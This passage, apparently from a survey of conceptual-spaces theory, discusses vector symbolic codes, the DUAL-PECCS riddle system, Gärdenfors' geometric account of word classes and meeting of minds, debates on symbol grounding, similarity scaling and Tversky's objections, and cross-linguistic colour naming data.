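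Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, built the core of the programming language Lisp from such operations. Lisp stores everything as nested pairs, and they encoded each pair by binding one member to a "left" marker and the other to a "right" marker. Since Lisp can express any computation, vector codes can in principle represent any syntax, including negation and quantifiers, though only to a finite precision. This ability depends partly on the clean-up memory, which in their version is a lookup table that also stores the members of each pair. They accept that a format that can "technically" represent anything isn't necessarily natural or easy to use.

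Chris Eliasmith and his colleagues developed a version of this approach, called semantic pointers, to model the brain. They interpret the activity of a population of neurons as a vector and combine such vectors by similar operations. Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017), in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, report that semantic pointers reproduced three classic studies of categorisation, one based on prototypes, one on stored examples and one on background theories. Eliasmith and two colleagues also used them to encode WordNet, a large database of English words and the relations between them. Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari regard semantic pointers as compatible with conceptual spaces and think that both could handle typical pet fish, but they object that semantic pointers don't explain how a mind chooses among several representations of the same concept.

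Random codes don't capture how similar concepts are, a weakness Gärdenfors had also found in symbols. The code for "apple" is no closer to the code for "pear" than to the code for "hammer". *Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry* (2025) cites an argument by Piantadosi and colleagues that high-dimensional vectors suit human concepts because they can encode graded similarity as well as composition. But the similarity has to be put into the vectors, either by training or by design.

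Goldowsky and Sarathy (2024), in *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace*, design it in by taking it from a conceptual space. They give each dimension a random list of complex numbers $e^{i\phi_j}$, whose angles $\phi_j$ follow a bell curve with spread $\sigma$. To encode the value $p$ on that dimension, they raise every entry to the power $p$, which multiplies its angle by $p$. The similarity of the codes for two values $p$ and $q$ is the average of $\cos((p-q)\phi_j)$, and for a long list this comes close to

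$$e^{-\sigma^2(p-q)^2/2}$$

Nearby values therefore have similar codes. With $\sigma=\pi/7$, one of the spreads they tried, a difference of 1 gives a similarity of 0.90 and a difference of 5 gives 0.08. Similarity follows the same bell-shaped curve as the response of a radial basis unit, so these long codes preserve the distances of the original low-dimensional space.

They tested the method on one analogy, "purple is to blue as orange is to what?". In a conceptual space, the answer is found by starting at orange and making the same move that leads from purple to blue. In the long codes, binding adds the exponents, so the system gets the answer by binding the codes for orange and blue with the inverse of the code for purple. A decoding network then read off the result by choosing among 41 values on each of three dimensions, or 68,921 combinations. In two rounds, it found the combination closest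 to yellow.

The demonstration is very small. The researchers supplied the colour dimensions and the prototypes, and left the search for relevant dimensions to future work. They concede that ordinary three-number vectors would be simpler here. They used long codes because neurons could plausibly implement them and because the same codes could support other functions in a larger system.

A scene shows the advantage of the merger better. *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (2025) describes codes of this kind for continuous positions, called spatial semantic pointers, which a system can combine with codes for objects. If $S(x,y)$ is the code for a position, then

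$$\text{APPLE}\otimes S(2,3)+\text{KNIFE}\otimes S(5,1)$$

represents an apple and a knife on a table, and binding the whole expression with $S(1,0)$ moves both of them one step along the first axis. A single vector holds the identities of the objects, their positions and the pairing between them. This comes closer to a common format than a conceptual space does by itself, and the conceptual space still supplies the dimensions and distances.

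### DUAL-PECCS

The best-documented test of conceptual spaces as a link within an architecture is DUAL-PECCS, which Lieto, Radicioni and Rho built to answer simple riddles such as "the animal that eats bananas" (*Dual PECCS*, 2016). The system pairs a conceptual space with an ontology, a large store of logical definitions such as "whales are mammals". This division follows the psychological theory that people have fast, automatic processes and slow, rule-following ones.

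The system extracts the features in a riddle and compares them with points in the conceptual space, using only the dimensions that the riddle mentions. Some points are prototypes, such as a typical tiger, and others are exemplars, such as a white tiger. If an exemplar is close enough, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it chooses the closest point. It then uses the ontology to check whether the answer is consistent with the riddle. If not, the system tries its next-best answer.

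For the riddle about a big fish that eats plankton, the space returns "whale". People give the same answer, but the ontology rejects it because whales aren't fish. The system then finds the whale shark, which passes the check, and reports both answers.

On 112 riddles, DUAL-PECCS gave the same answer as people in 100 cases (89.3 per cent) when the researchers entered the features by hand, and in 87 (77.7 per cent) when it had to extract them from the text. In 21 of the 100 correct answers, it chose an exemplar where people had the general prototype in mind. For "the animal that eats bananas", it retrieved a particular species, the roloway monkey, because its rule favours any exemplar that fits over the prototype. Today's language models can answer riddles like these without a hand-built space, so the result matters mainly as evidence that the two components can work together.

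Lieto and colleagues later measured how much each component contributed. The ontology changed the conceptual space's answer in one of 112 cases, that of the whale. The ontology alone gave the expected answer twice, and DBpedia, a structured version of Wikipedia, gave it three times. The riddles suit the conceptual space because they describe typical appearances and habits, which ontologies mostly leave out. Lieto and colleagues expect the ontology to do much better on concepts with strict definitions, such as those in mathematics.

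The space contained about 300 concepts, while the ontology had more than 230,000, and the designers made some arbitrary choices when filling in the space. For instance, they numbered kinds of movement from 1 for swimming to 8 for flying, with digging at 2 and crawling at 3. On this scale, digging is closer to swimming than flying is, though nothing suggests that it is more similar. Lieto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet built a conceptual space comparable in size to the large ontologies.

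DUAL-PECCS shows that a conceptual space can fit into quite different architectures. Its builders integrated it with ACT-R and CLARION, and *Towards a Unifying Framework for Conceptual Representation and Reasoning in Cognitive Systems* (Lieto, Radicioni and colleagues, 2016) extended the work to SOAR and LIDA. But a table, rather than geometry, connects the space to the ontology. It links the WordNet identification numbers of entries in the space to the ontology's own class numbers, for those classes that the builders could match. The system never translates "whales are mammals" into regions or passes distances to the ontology. It uses similarity in the space to find a likely answer, then passes the answer's name to a component that reasons in another format. This supports conceptual spaces as a useful intermediary, but not as a format that could replace the others. Chella and colleagues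 similarly recommend them "integrated with other representational formalisms".

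## How words attach to regions, and whether that gives them meaning

A table like the one in DUAL-PECCS could pair a name with any region. Gärdenfors thinks words in human languages name only certain kinds of region, and that the kind depends on the word's grammatical class. If he is right, a child who hears a new word can infer a lot about its meaning from its place in the sentence.

### Word classes as kinds of region

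Children learn at school that nouns stand for things and verbs for actions. Linguists usually rely on grammatical tests instead, such as whether a word has a plural or a past tense. Gärdenfors tries to make the school definitions precise by matching each word class to its own kind of geometric object. He limits the proposal to Indo-European languages and to basic words that children learn early.

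| Word class | What a word stands for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective | A convex region of one domain | red, long |
| Noun | Linked regions in several domains | apple, dog |
| Manner verb | A convex set of force patterns | push, walk |
| Result verb | A convex set of changes in one domain | heat, cross |
| Locative preposition | A convex set of places | near, behind |
| Directional preposition | A convex set of paths | into, through |

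Every word class in the table except nouns stays within one domain, which Gärdenfors calls the single-domain thesis. This would make learning much easier. A child who distinguishes six domains has only six to consider for a new adjective, but if the word could combine domains freely, she would have 63 possible sets of domains to consider. Once she knows the right domain, a few examples show her roughly where the region is.

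Nouns differ in which domains they involve and how much weight each domain has. "Roe" and "caviar" both mean fish eggs, but "roe" emphasizes their biology and "caviar" their use as food. "Happy apple" sounds odd because the concept of an apple has no region in the domain of emotions.

Some adjectives have no fixed region. Warglien and Gärdenfors (2011), in *Semantics, conceptual spaces, and the meeting of minds*, point out that a tall chihuahua is not a tall dog. They treat "tall" as the upper part of the range of heights for the noun it modifies, so the word stays within one dimension but its region changes with the noun. Suppose chihuahuas stand 15 to 23 centimetres high, dogs in general stand 15 to 85, and "tall" means the top quarter of the range. A tall chihuahua then measures at least 21 centimetres and a tall dog at least 67.5.

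Gärdenfors adopts linguists' distinction between manner verbs, such as "wipe", which describe how someone acts, and result verbs, such as "clean", which describe what changes. He places manner verbs in the domain of force, where "push" is an arrow with a direction and a strength. A result verb is an arrow from an old state to a new one, so "heat" points up the temperature scale. Verbs with similar arrows have similar meanings, which is why "walk" is closer to "jog" than to "throw". Adverbs adjust the arrow, so adding "strongly" to "push" makes it longer.

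Prepositions mostly describe spatial relations, but some also involve forces. A cup is on a table if its weight presses down and the table pushes back. When a balloon floats up against a ceiling lamp, the lamp is above the balloon and touches it, yet people hesitate to say that the lamp is on the balloon.

Prepositions also require a different meaning of "between". Suppose "far from the house" means more than 8 metres away. A point 10 metres east of the house and a point 10 metres north of it are both far, but the point halfway along the straight line between them is only about 7.1 metres away. "Far" is therefore not convex in the ordinary sense. Gärdenfors instead describes places by direction and distance, or polar coordinates. The point halfway between the two is then 10 metres north-east of the house, and "far" is convex. He says in the abstract of *Applications of Convexity in Semantics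 for Natural Language* (2024) that colour words need polar convexity too. Polar coordinates are natural for a creature that looks out from where it stands, and they suit colour because hue is circular. But if a theorist may pick the coordinates after seeing which words exist, the convexity claim becomes much harder to refute.

### Words that should not exist

The thesis rules out single words for "long and hot" and "green or orange", along with many others. No verb should mean "walk and burn", which mixes a manner of moving with a different kind of change, or "crawl or run", which skips the ways of moving in between. English seems to have none of these words, but a theorist can easily invent absurd meanings that no one would want a word for. Real words that seem to break the rule are harder cases.

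Some words seem to conflict with the thesis that the meaning of an adjective or verb draws on a single domain. "Muggy" means warm and humid, and "ripe", said of a pear, covers colour, softness and taste. "Alleged" belongs to no domain that anyone could draw. Among verbs, "guillotine" specifies both what the executioner does and what happens to the victim, and "climb" often combines going up with clambering. In linguistics, Kracht and Klein (2012) replied directly to the thesis in *Against the single-domain constraint*.

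Gärdenfors has answers to some of these cases. "Alleged" and "guillotine" are not among a child's first words. "Muggy" might name a region in a single domain of how the air feels. The reaction-time tests for integral dimensions could check this by showing whether people can judge warmth while ignoring humidity. Without such a test, anyone could defend the thesis by inventing a domain for each word that seems to contradict it. Gärdenfors admits that much depends on how one describes abstract domains, and that he is "not certain how far I can push this thesis". He also accepts that adverbs such as "very" attach to any domain, and that prepositions move between domains when people use them metaphorically, as in "at noon" or "in pain".

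He falls back on treating the thesis as a rule of thumb for learners. A child who assumes that any new word other than a noun concerns a single domain will usually be right, even if the adult language has exceptions. This version is more plausible, and researchers could test it on the words that children learn first.

Another difficulty is that languages divide the same domain differently. *Where are the concepts?* describes this variation as dramatic and infers that either ordinary concepts depend heavily on language or names are not a direct route to concepts. It examines what names and similarity judgements can each reveal about the underlying concepts. Speakers of English, Dutch, Spanish and Japanese named 36 video clips of people moving about and judged how similar the movements were. Gärdenfors can accept different divisions, since each may consist of convex regions, but a named region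 is then not automatically a concept that all people share.

### Sentences as events

Gärdenfors proposes that a sentence typically expresses an event. Logicians usually explain a sentence's meaning by the conditions under which it is true, but he thinks this explains little about how people understand sentences. In the model he developed with Massimo Warglien, a typical event has an agent, a force, a patient (the thing acted on) and a result. When Oscar pulls a sled up a hill, Oscar is the agent, his pull is the force, the sled is the patient and its change of place is the result. An event can lack an agent, as when a ball rolls down a hill.

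The result depends on the agent's force and on whatever opposes it:

$$F_{\text{total}}=F_{\text{agent}}+F_{\text{counter}}$$

If a girl pushes a closed door with a force of 50 units and her brother pushes back with 30, the remaining force of 20 opens the door. If he also pushes with 50, the forces cancel and the door stays shut. Gärdenfors counts this balance of forces as a state, which is a special case of an event. By "force" he means whatever the brain represents when it sees someone push, which need not match force in physics.

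In the model, agents and patients are things while forces and results are not, which explains why sentences in so many languages combine noun phrases with verb phrases. The model also shows how speakers can describe one event in several ways. "Victoria scrubs" gives the agent and the force, "Victoria cleans the table" gives the agent, the patient and the result, and "Victoria scrubs the table clean" gives all four. English speakers say a bottle is "floating into" a cave, putting the manner in the verb and the result in "into". Spanish speakers prefer to put the result in the verb, "entra", and can add "flotando" for the manner.

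Separate places for agent and patient also distinguish "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog", which a single point could not do. But this distinction depends on the labels on the places, which are not regions of any domain. "Seven is a prime number" is a harder case because nothing acts or changes. "No child ate an apple" denies that a certain kind of event took place rather than describing one. Bolt and colleagues noted in 2016 that Gärdenfors had not given a systematic method for using grammar to combine regions, and in 2024 he still described his account of syntax as only a brief outline.

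### How two speakers can agree

No two people have had the same experiences, so their conceptual spaces probably differ. Communication must then work without identical meanings. Warglien and Gärdenfors's solution is a "meeting of minds", which happens when the speakers' representations become compatible enough for the purpose of the conversation.

In their simplest example, which involves no words, a child points at an apple and watches where her father looks. If he follows her finger to the bowl instead, she points again. Eventually he is looking at the apple, she can see that he is, and neither has a reason to adjust further. Mathematicians call such a state a fixed point, meaning a state $x$ for which $f(x)=x$, where the function $f$ turns each state into the next.

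Conversations often work the same way. In a 1987 experiment by Garrod and Anderson, pairs of players had to find each other in a computer maze by talking. They pictured the maze differently but converged on descriptions that preserved what mattered, such as which places were close together.

Warglien and Gärdenfors generalise from these cases with a theorem that the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1910. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the two speakers' spaces. A state of the conversation is a pair $(x_1,x_2)$, with one point in each space. One round of talk takes the speakers from this pair to another, so it is a function

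$$f: C_1\times C_2\to C_1\times C_2$$

If both spaces are convex and compact, and $f$ is continuous, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point. "Compact" here means that the space is bounded and includes its boundary. "Continuous" means that small changes in what the speakers have in mind lead to small changes in how they react, so the exchange preserves similarity.

The proof is easy for a single scale from 0 to 1. The function cannot map 0 below 0 or 1 above 1, so its graph starts on or above the diagonal line $f(x)=x$ and ends on or below it. A graph without jumps must meet the diagonal somewhere, and where they meet, $x$ is a fixed point.

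If any one of these conditions fails, there may be no fixed point. Weight has no upper limit, so if each round of conversation adds a kilogram to everyone's estimate, the estimates never settle. A circle of hues is not convex, and if each round shifts every hue by 10 degrees, no hue stays where it was. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rule with a jump can also lack a fixed point, such as one that sends every value below 0.5 to 1 and every other value to 0.

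The last condition seems hard to reconcile with language, because words are discrete but the things they describe vary continuously. A tiny rise in temperature can change a speaker's word from "warm" to "hot". Warglien and Gärdenfors reply that a finite set of prototypes can approximate a continuous function. Suppose Ann's typical warm and hot baths are 36 and 42 degrees, while Ben's are 34 and 42. Each of Ann's prototypes maps to Ben's prototype for the same word, and linear interpolation gives the values in between. A bath of 39 degrees, halfway between Ann's two prototypes, then corresponds to one of 38 degrees for Ben.

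The mathematics is sound, and with enough prototypes the approximation can be as close as one likes. But the straight lines help only if speakers can convey where a thing lies between prototypes. If Ann said only "warm", Ben would respond in the same way to every bath she described with that word. She has to say "warm, nearly hot" or rock an outstretched hand. Warglien and Gärdenfors count gestures and tone of voice among the resources of conversation.

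### What the theorem leaves open

Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists. Suppose Ann and Ben each place the softness of a ripe pear on a ten-point scale. Ann starts at 2 and Ben at 8. If each moves halfway towards the other, both arrive at 5. If Ben had started at 4, they would have arrived at 3. Every pair of equal numbers is a fixed point of this conversation, and the theorem does not determine which one they reach.

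Brouwer's theorem also doesn't show that the speakers will reach a fixed point. If Ann and Ben each adopt the other's previous opinion, they go from 2 and 8 to 8 and 2, then back again, forever. Their reactions are continuous and fixed points exist, but the conversation never reaches one. Warglien and Gärdenfors say that talk converges if each exchange narrows the range of remaining possibilities. They connect this condition with the philosopher Paul Grice's advice to speakers to be informative and truthful. It explains successful conversation far better than Brouwer's theorem does, though real conversations may or may not meet it.

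The theorem does not guarantee agreement. If Ann and Ben never change their minds, the function leaves every pair where it is, so every pair is a fixed point, including 2 and 8. A fixed point is a meeting of minds only if the speakers would keep adjusting for as long as they misunderstood each other, and the theorem does not ensure that they would. In the case of the shifting hues, adding saturation turns the circle into a convex disc and restores a fixed point, but that point is the grey in the middle, so Ann and Ben would agree only about grey.

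Warglien and Gärdenfors accept several of these limits. They say a fixed point need not be the best outcome for the speakers, and that the speakers may still mean different things. They mention a 1960 court case in which two companies had agreed well enough to sign a contract for "chicken" but then could not agree on what the word covered.

The argument also gives only weak support to the idea that concepts are convex. Brouwer's theorem concerns the whole space in which the exchange takes place, and the colour solid has the same shape however speakers divide it into words. Even the space doesn't have to be convex. If you stretch a disc into a crescent without tearing it, every continuous function from the crescent to itself still has a fixed point. Warglien and Gärdenfors say in a footnote that they do not regard convexity as necessary, and present their argument as an inference to the best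 explanation.

In their account, the world affects what people agree on through what is at stake. If two people agree to meet in a large square without saying where, any spot would do, but if it is raining and only one spot has shelter, they will probably both choose that one. Stakes can also destroy an agreement. Two foragers might settle on a region for "edible mushroom" that includes a poisonous species, but their agreement would last only until they ate that species and got sick.

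### Whether regions ground symbols

Gärdenfors claimed in 1997 that conceptual spaces "will solve the symbol grounding problem". He reasoned that linking a symbol to a space in the mind is enough to give it meaning, and that the external world matters only in judging whether a sentence is true. He also suggested that the problem is partly an artefact of the symbolic approach, in which symbols are separated from their meaning and then have to be reconnected to it.

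Regions break the circle of Harnad's dictionary because looking up "sour" leads to a part of taste space rather than to more words. Someone can use that region to sort lemons from bananas and to judge that a lime is closer to a lemon than to a banana, which no string of characters would allow.

But a region has only a shape and a position among other regions, and these do not determine what it represents. The fruit robot used a probe to record sweetness and sourness. If an engineer disconnected the probe and fed in the temperature and humidity of rooms on the same two scales, the prototypes, distances and borders could all stay the same, but the region that used to cover sour fruit would now cover humid rooms. The first dimension represented sweetness because of its connection to the probe.

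The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that "meanings ain't in the head". He could not tell an elm from a beech. His mental pictures of the two trees were the same, so both would presumably occupy the same region of a conceptual space. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms and not beeches. If he was right, a word's meaning cannot consist only of a region in the speaker's head.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière distinguish five things that people have called grounding. Referential grounding connects a representation with the thing in the world it is about. Sensorimotor grounding connects it with perception and action. The other three connect it with other representations, with the shared understanding of people in a conversation, and with stored knowledge such as a database. Mollo and Millière think that the problem Harnad raised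 is about reference, and that sensorimotor grounding does not solve it.

A system that learns from both pictures and captions receives each as a list of numbers, and training brings the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. This connects one internal representation with another. If the numbers for the caption lack whatever would make the word "apple" be about apples, the numbers for the picture may lack it too. Mollo and Millière conclude that neither extra senses nor a body is sufficient for referential grounding. They also argue that neither is necessary, so a language model trained only on text might achieve it.

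Mollo and Millière think a representation's meaning depends on how it is connected to the world and how that connection arose. A state is about apples if it carries information about apples and if evolution, learning or training kept it for that reason. This history also makes mistakes possible, since a state that was kept for tracking apples is in error when a wax apple triggers it. They think some language models meet these conditions because human raters reward good answers during training, and whether an answer is good often depends on facts. One could object that raters reward answers that seem true to them, even when those answers are false. Mollo and Millière do not claim that such models understand anything.

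Conceptual spaces, as Gärdenfors described them in 1997, provide sensorimotor grounding at most. On this view, he solved a real problem, but it was different from the one he named.

### Whether regions are concepts

The philosopher Christopher Gauker accepts that similarity spaces exist but denies that their regions are concepts. In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as* (2017), he defines concepts as the building blocks of the thoughts that sentences express. For example, the concept of a mammal is part of the thought expressed by "Some mammals lay eggs." He had argued ten years earlier in *A critique of the similarity space theory of concepts* (2007) that regions cannot be parts of judgements in this way.

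A thermometer reading of 38 degrees is a measurement, but it isn't a judgment that a certain child has a fever, because it doesn't pick out the child or assign her to a kind. Gauker thinks that a point in a similarity space is a reading of this sort on many dimensions at once. When someone looks at a wooden armchair, the point would lie in the regions for "chair", "armchair" and "wooden furniture", and nothing about the point determines which of these the person is thinking of.

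Gauker also describes a person who sees an ostrich for the first time and doesn't recognise it as a bird. The ostrich lies outside the person's region for "bird". Somebody then explains that it is a bird, and the region expands to include it. If the concept were the region, the person would now have a different concept. But Gauker says the person learned that the old concept applied to the ostrich all along.

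Gärdenfors can partly answer this, because he considers it an advantage of his theory that concepts change with experience. A concept might remain the same when its borders move, as a city does when it grows. This answers the complaint about identity, but it doesn't explain why the person was wrong before. If the old region was the whole meaning of "bird", then "that is not a bird" was true in the person's own sense of the word. Calling it a mistake requires a standard outside the region, such as what other speakers mean or what birds really are, so Gauker's example raises the question of reference again.

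Gauker holds that concepts are words. Robert Briscoe (2014), reviewing Gauker's book *Words and Images*, explains that on this view a mind has reason to draw stable boundaries only when it needs to decide whether a word applies. A squirrel can judge whether a branch is near enough to jump to, but that boundary shifts with its needs. Briscoe finds this implausible. Whether a squirrel starts to eat or bury something may depend on how much it resembles an acorn, and a male bowerbird may dance only for a bird that looks enough like a female. He grants that such examples don't make the regions full concepts, but they suggest that animals had boundaries between kinds before there were words for them. *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image* goes further, arguing that images already apply to some things and not to others, which is all that the logician Gottlob Frege required of a concept.

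Gauker and Gärdenfors disagree less about how people use words than about what concepts are. According to Briscoe, Gauker's rule for saying "that's a dog" requires the new scene to lie between its two nearest neighbours among scenes labelled "that's a dog", and not between its two nearest neighbours among scenes labelled "that's not a dog". This condition resembles convexity but applies only to nearby scenes. A robot that followed Gauker's rule would behave much like one that followed Gärdenfors', so an engineer could ignore the dispute. The dispute matters more for the claim that minds use conceptual spaces, because a theory of perceived similarity explains less than a theory of thought.

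### Where reference could come from

Warglien and Gärdenfors answer Putnam by insisting that meanings are in the heads of language users, when their minds meet. They argue that people can talk and agree about unicorns, so a word can have meaning without referring to anything real. This is a fair point about fiction, but it doesn't show that the rest of language can do without reference. Gärdenfors brings in the world when someone asks whether a sentence is true, but to check whether "that is an elm" is true, one must already know which trees "elm" covers. If the speaker's region for "elm" also covers beeches, the speaker will wrongly judge the sentence true of a beech.

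A better reply, which Putnam himself favoured, appeals to communication. A person who can't tell elms from beeches can still mean elms by deferring to people who can. In terms of the meeting of minds, the speaker is ready to adjust whenever a botanist objects. The word's reference then depends on the whole community and on the trees its experts have examined. Meaning is still partly in people's heads, though no one person has all of it. But this leaves open how the experts' regions are connected to actual elms.

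For them, and for anyone's first words, the connection probably has to come from the dimensions. Mapping Ignorance's *Meaning and the meeting of minds* (2013) asks where the dimensions come from, since they seem to be concepts themselves and would then need a more primitive space. Gauker's thermometer example helps Gärdenfors here, because a thermometer responds to temperature without having a concept of it. A dimension can likewise be a measurement rather than a concept, in which case it doesn't need a more primitive space.

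Gärdenfors' later work on invariants may explain what a measurement is a measurement of, which his 1997 claim did not. He holds that evolution selected the invariants that mattered for survival, and that learners build their dimensions from these. If a creature's sense of sweetness exists because it helped its ancestors find sugar, that sense has the kind of history that Mollo and Millière require. The same geometry without that history, as in the robot with the rewired probe, would not be about sugar.

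## Similarity experiments and colour naming across languages

To find out whether people have conceptual spaces, psychologists need to measure how far apart things are in someone's mind. They usually do this by asking people how alike the things are. In 1954 the Swedish psychologist Gösta Ekman had 31 people rate the similarity of all 91 pairs of 14 coloured lights. He analysed the average ratings and concluded that five factors lay behind them: violet, blue, green, yellow and red. In 1962 Roger Shepard applied a different statistical method, multidimensional scaling, to the same averages, and the colours formed a ring. The lights differed mainly in wavelength, which runs along a straight scale, but in the ring violet and red, from opposite ends of that scale, were close together.

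### From ratings to a map

The program starts with 14 points in arbitrary positions. It compares the distance between every two points with the rating for that pair, moves the points to reduce the mismatch, and repeats this until no small move helps. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is called stress:

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum(d_{ij}-\hat d_{ij})^2}{\sum d_{ij}^2}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$ on the map, and $\hat d_{ij}$ is the distance the ratings imply. Shepard's version uses only the order of the ratings, so people don't have to use the rating scale evenly. The table can also contain measures of similarity other than ratings. For example, *Universal trends and specific deviations* treats colour words from many languages as similar if they cover many of the same colours, and obtains a three-dimensional map of the words.

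The method nearly always produces a map, even from meaningless numbers. Four items have six distances between them. Four points in three dimensions have twelve coordinates, and six remain adjustable after we discount shifting and turning the whole map, so almost any six ratings will fit. In fact, $n$ items always fit into $n-1$ dimensions if the researcher may add the same constant to every distance. Ekman's table was a much harder test, because a flat map of 14 points has only 25 adjustable numbers to fit 91 ratings. Adding dimensions never worsens the best possible fit, so a researcher also needs a reason to stop adding them.

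A good fit doesn't identify the quality dimensions either. Rotating a Euclidean map leaves every distance unchanged, so the axes could point in any direction. In 1970 Carroll and Chang dealt with this by assuming that people share a map but stretch its axes by different amounts, in effect giving each person their own salience weights. Only certain axes can then account for the differences between people. Averaging across people hides such differences, and Ashby, Maddox and Lee showed in 1994 that it can make a group's judgements look more like distances in a simple space than any single person's do.

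A better test is whether the map predicts judgements not used to make it. A researcher can leave out some of the pairs and predict them, or place a new item using a few comparisons and predict the rest. Another test is whether the map predicts something other than similarity, such as which items people confuse or where they stop using a word.

### When similarity does not behave like distance

All of this assumes that dissimilarity works like distance, which is the same in both directions. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky reported that similarity judgements often depend on the direction of comparison. He gave people 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other in each pair. People tended to judge the less prominent country more similar to the prominent one than the other way round. For example, they judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea.

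Distances also obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tversky's counterexample was that Jamaica resembles Cuba because they are close together, and Cuba resembled the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were not alike at all. Ratings alone can't refute the inequality, because the rating scale has no fixed zero. If people rate three differences as 1, 1 and 5, adding 3 to each gives 4, 4 and 8, which fit on a straight line. Tversky and Itamar Gati solved this problem in 1982 by adding other assumptions of the usual geometric models, and they found violations for separable dimensions. These violations matter to Gärdenfors because he adds distances across separable domains.

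Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, then

$$s(a,b)=\theta f(A\cap B)-\alpha f(A\setminus B)-\beta f(B\setminus A)$$

The function $f$ measures how much a set of features matters. Suppose North Korea and China share 4 features, North Korea has 2 of its own and China has 10. If $f$ counts features, and $\theta=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, then North Korea's similarity to China is $4-1-1=2$, while China's similarity to North Korea is $4-5-0.2=-1.2$. The order matters because $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the features that only the first country has reduce the similarity more.

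One reply keeps the distances but lets the salience weights change. Suppose two dimensions represent location and politics, with Jamaica at (0,0), Cuba at (1,9) and the Soviet Union at (10,10). People comparing Jamaica with Cuba might give location a weight of 0.9 and politics 0.1, making the distance $0.9+0.9=1.8$. For Cuba and the Soviet Union they might swap the weights, which again gives 1.8. Jamaica and the Soviet Union are 10 apart with either set of weights. The judgements together appear to break the triangle inequality, although the distances under each set of weights obey it.

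Tversky's data show that context affects judgments of similarity. When people chose which of Sweden, Poland and Hungary was most similar to Austria, 49 per cent chose Sweden and 36 per cent Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14 per cent chose Sweden and 60 per cent chose Hungary. It was natural to group the first four countries by politics, since two were communist, and the second four by geography, since two were Nordic. Gärdenfors's theory allows for this because the weights it gives to dimensions depend on context. But such weights explain asymmetric similarity judgments only if they also depend on which item comes first.

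Carol Krumhansl offered another reply in 1978. She suggested that things seem less alike when they lie in a crowded part of the space, where people make finer distinctions. If $\delta(x)$ is the density of items around $x$, the perceived difference is

$$d'(x,y)=d(x,y)+\alpha\,\delta(x)+\beta\,\delta(y)$$

Reversing the order changes this by $(\alpha-\beta)(\delta(x)-\delta(y))$, so the judgement is asymmetric whenever the two densities differ and $\alpha \neq \beta$. The evidence that crowding has this effect is mixed.

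Both replies keep the geometric model by adding adjustable numbers. If the weights can change for every pair, the model can fit almost any result, so the weights are useful only when something else fixes them, such as the other items on the list.

Tversky and Wesley Hutchinson found in 1986 that spatial maps fit some kinds of material worse than others. On a flat map, at most five points can have the same point as their single nearest neighbour. They examined 100 data sets and found that most perceptual ones stayed within limits of this kind, while many conceptual ones did not. The worst cases were data sets that included the name of a category among its members. In one, "fruit" was the nearest neighbour of nearly all of 20 fruits. Gärdenfors has a good answer to that example, since his theory treats fruit as a region, and a region need not behave like a point. But the general pattern suggests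 that a spatial map is better justified for colours than for countries.

### Colour words in 110 languages

Colour is the best test of convexity because researchers measured the space independently of colour words. They commonly use CIELAB, a colour space whose axes run from black to white, red to green and blue to yellow. Its designers intended equal distances in the space to match equal perceived differences in colour.

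In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour words in 20 languages and argued that the words follow universal patterns. Critics objected to their methods, partly because the speakers all lived around San Francisco Bay. The World Color Survey began in 1976 in response. Kay and Cook report in *World Color Survey* that it covered 110 unwritten languages, with an average of 24 participants per language. Each participant named 330 coloured chips one at a time in random order, then picked the best examples of each word. The chips consisted of 40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, plus black, white and 8 greys.

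In *The semantics of color terms*, Jäger (2010) used these data to test Gärdenfors' prediction. Individual speakers' answers are very noisy, so he first looked for patterns that recur across words and languages. He made a table with a row for each word and a column for each chip, and applied principal component analysis. Fifteen components accounted for 91.6 per cent of the variation. He used the main components to smooth each speaker's categories, then assigned every chip to the word that fitted it best. None of these steps used the chips' positions in colour space.

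He then placed the chips in CIELAB space and had a program find the flat border that best separated each pair of categories. Flat borders enclose convex regions, as in a Voronoi tessellation, so together they gave the closest convex approximation of the speaker's categories that the program could find. On average, this approximation put 93.7 per cent of the chips in the right category. *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (Jäger, 2010) concludes that the data support Gärdenfors for all the world's languages.

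The figure describes the smoothed data. Smoothing removes slips and odd answers, but it could also remove real exceptions to convexity, especially ones found in only a few languages. However, the smoothing didn't use the chips' positions, so it had no built-in bias toward compact categories.

A bigger problem is that the chips, apart from the greys, come from the surface of the colour solid, where colours are about as vivid as they can be. Suppose vivid hues lie on a circle of radius 1, with orange at 45 degrees, yellow at 90 and green at 135. The point halfway along the straight line from orange to green is a duller yellow, 0.71 from the centre. The vivid chips are all on the rim, so none lies at that point. A single word for "green or orange" could therefore pass the test, although such a word is Gärdenfors' standard example of one that should not exist. The real solid is irregular and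 has three dimensions, so some gaps would show up, but including many dull and pale colours would make the test stricter.

The chips also differ only in colour, so they can't reveal whether a colour word depends on other properties. In 1955 the anthropologist Harold Conklin reported that the basic colour words of Hanunóo, a language of the Philippines, also distinguish wet and fresh things from dry ones. Such words seem to contradict the single-domain thesis.

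Convexity does not determine which colour words a language will have. The most common arrangement of the main colours in Jäger's analysis, at 41.9 per cent, had a single word for green and blue and separate words for white, red, yellow and black. Kay and his colleagues had proposed rules for which arrangements are possible, and 87.1 per cent of speakers followed them. But one arrangement they had ruled out occurred 61 times. It had one word for white and yellow, another for green and blue, and separate words for red and black. In *Colors, features and power laws*, Jäger finds a smooth transition from probable to improbable systems, with no sharp line between possible and impossible ones.

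### Borderline colours

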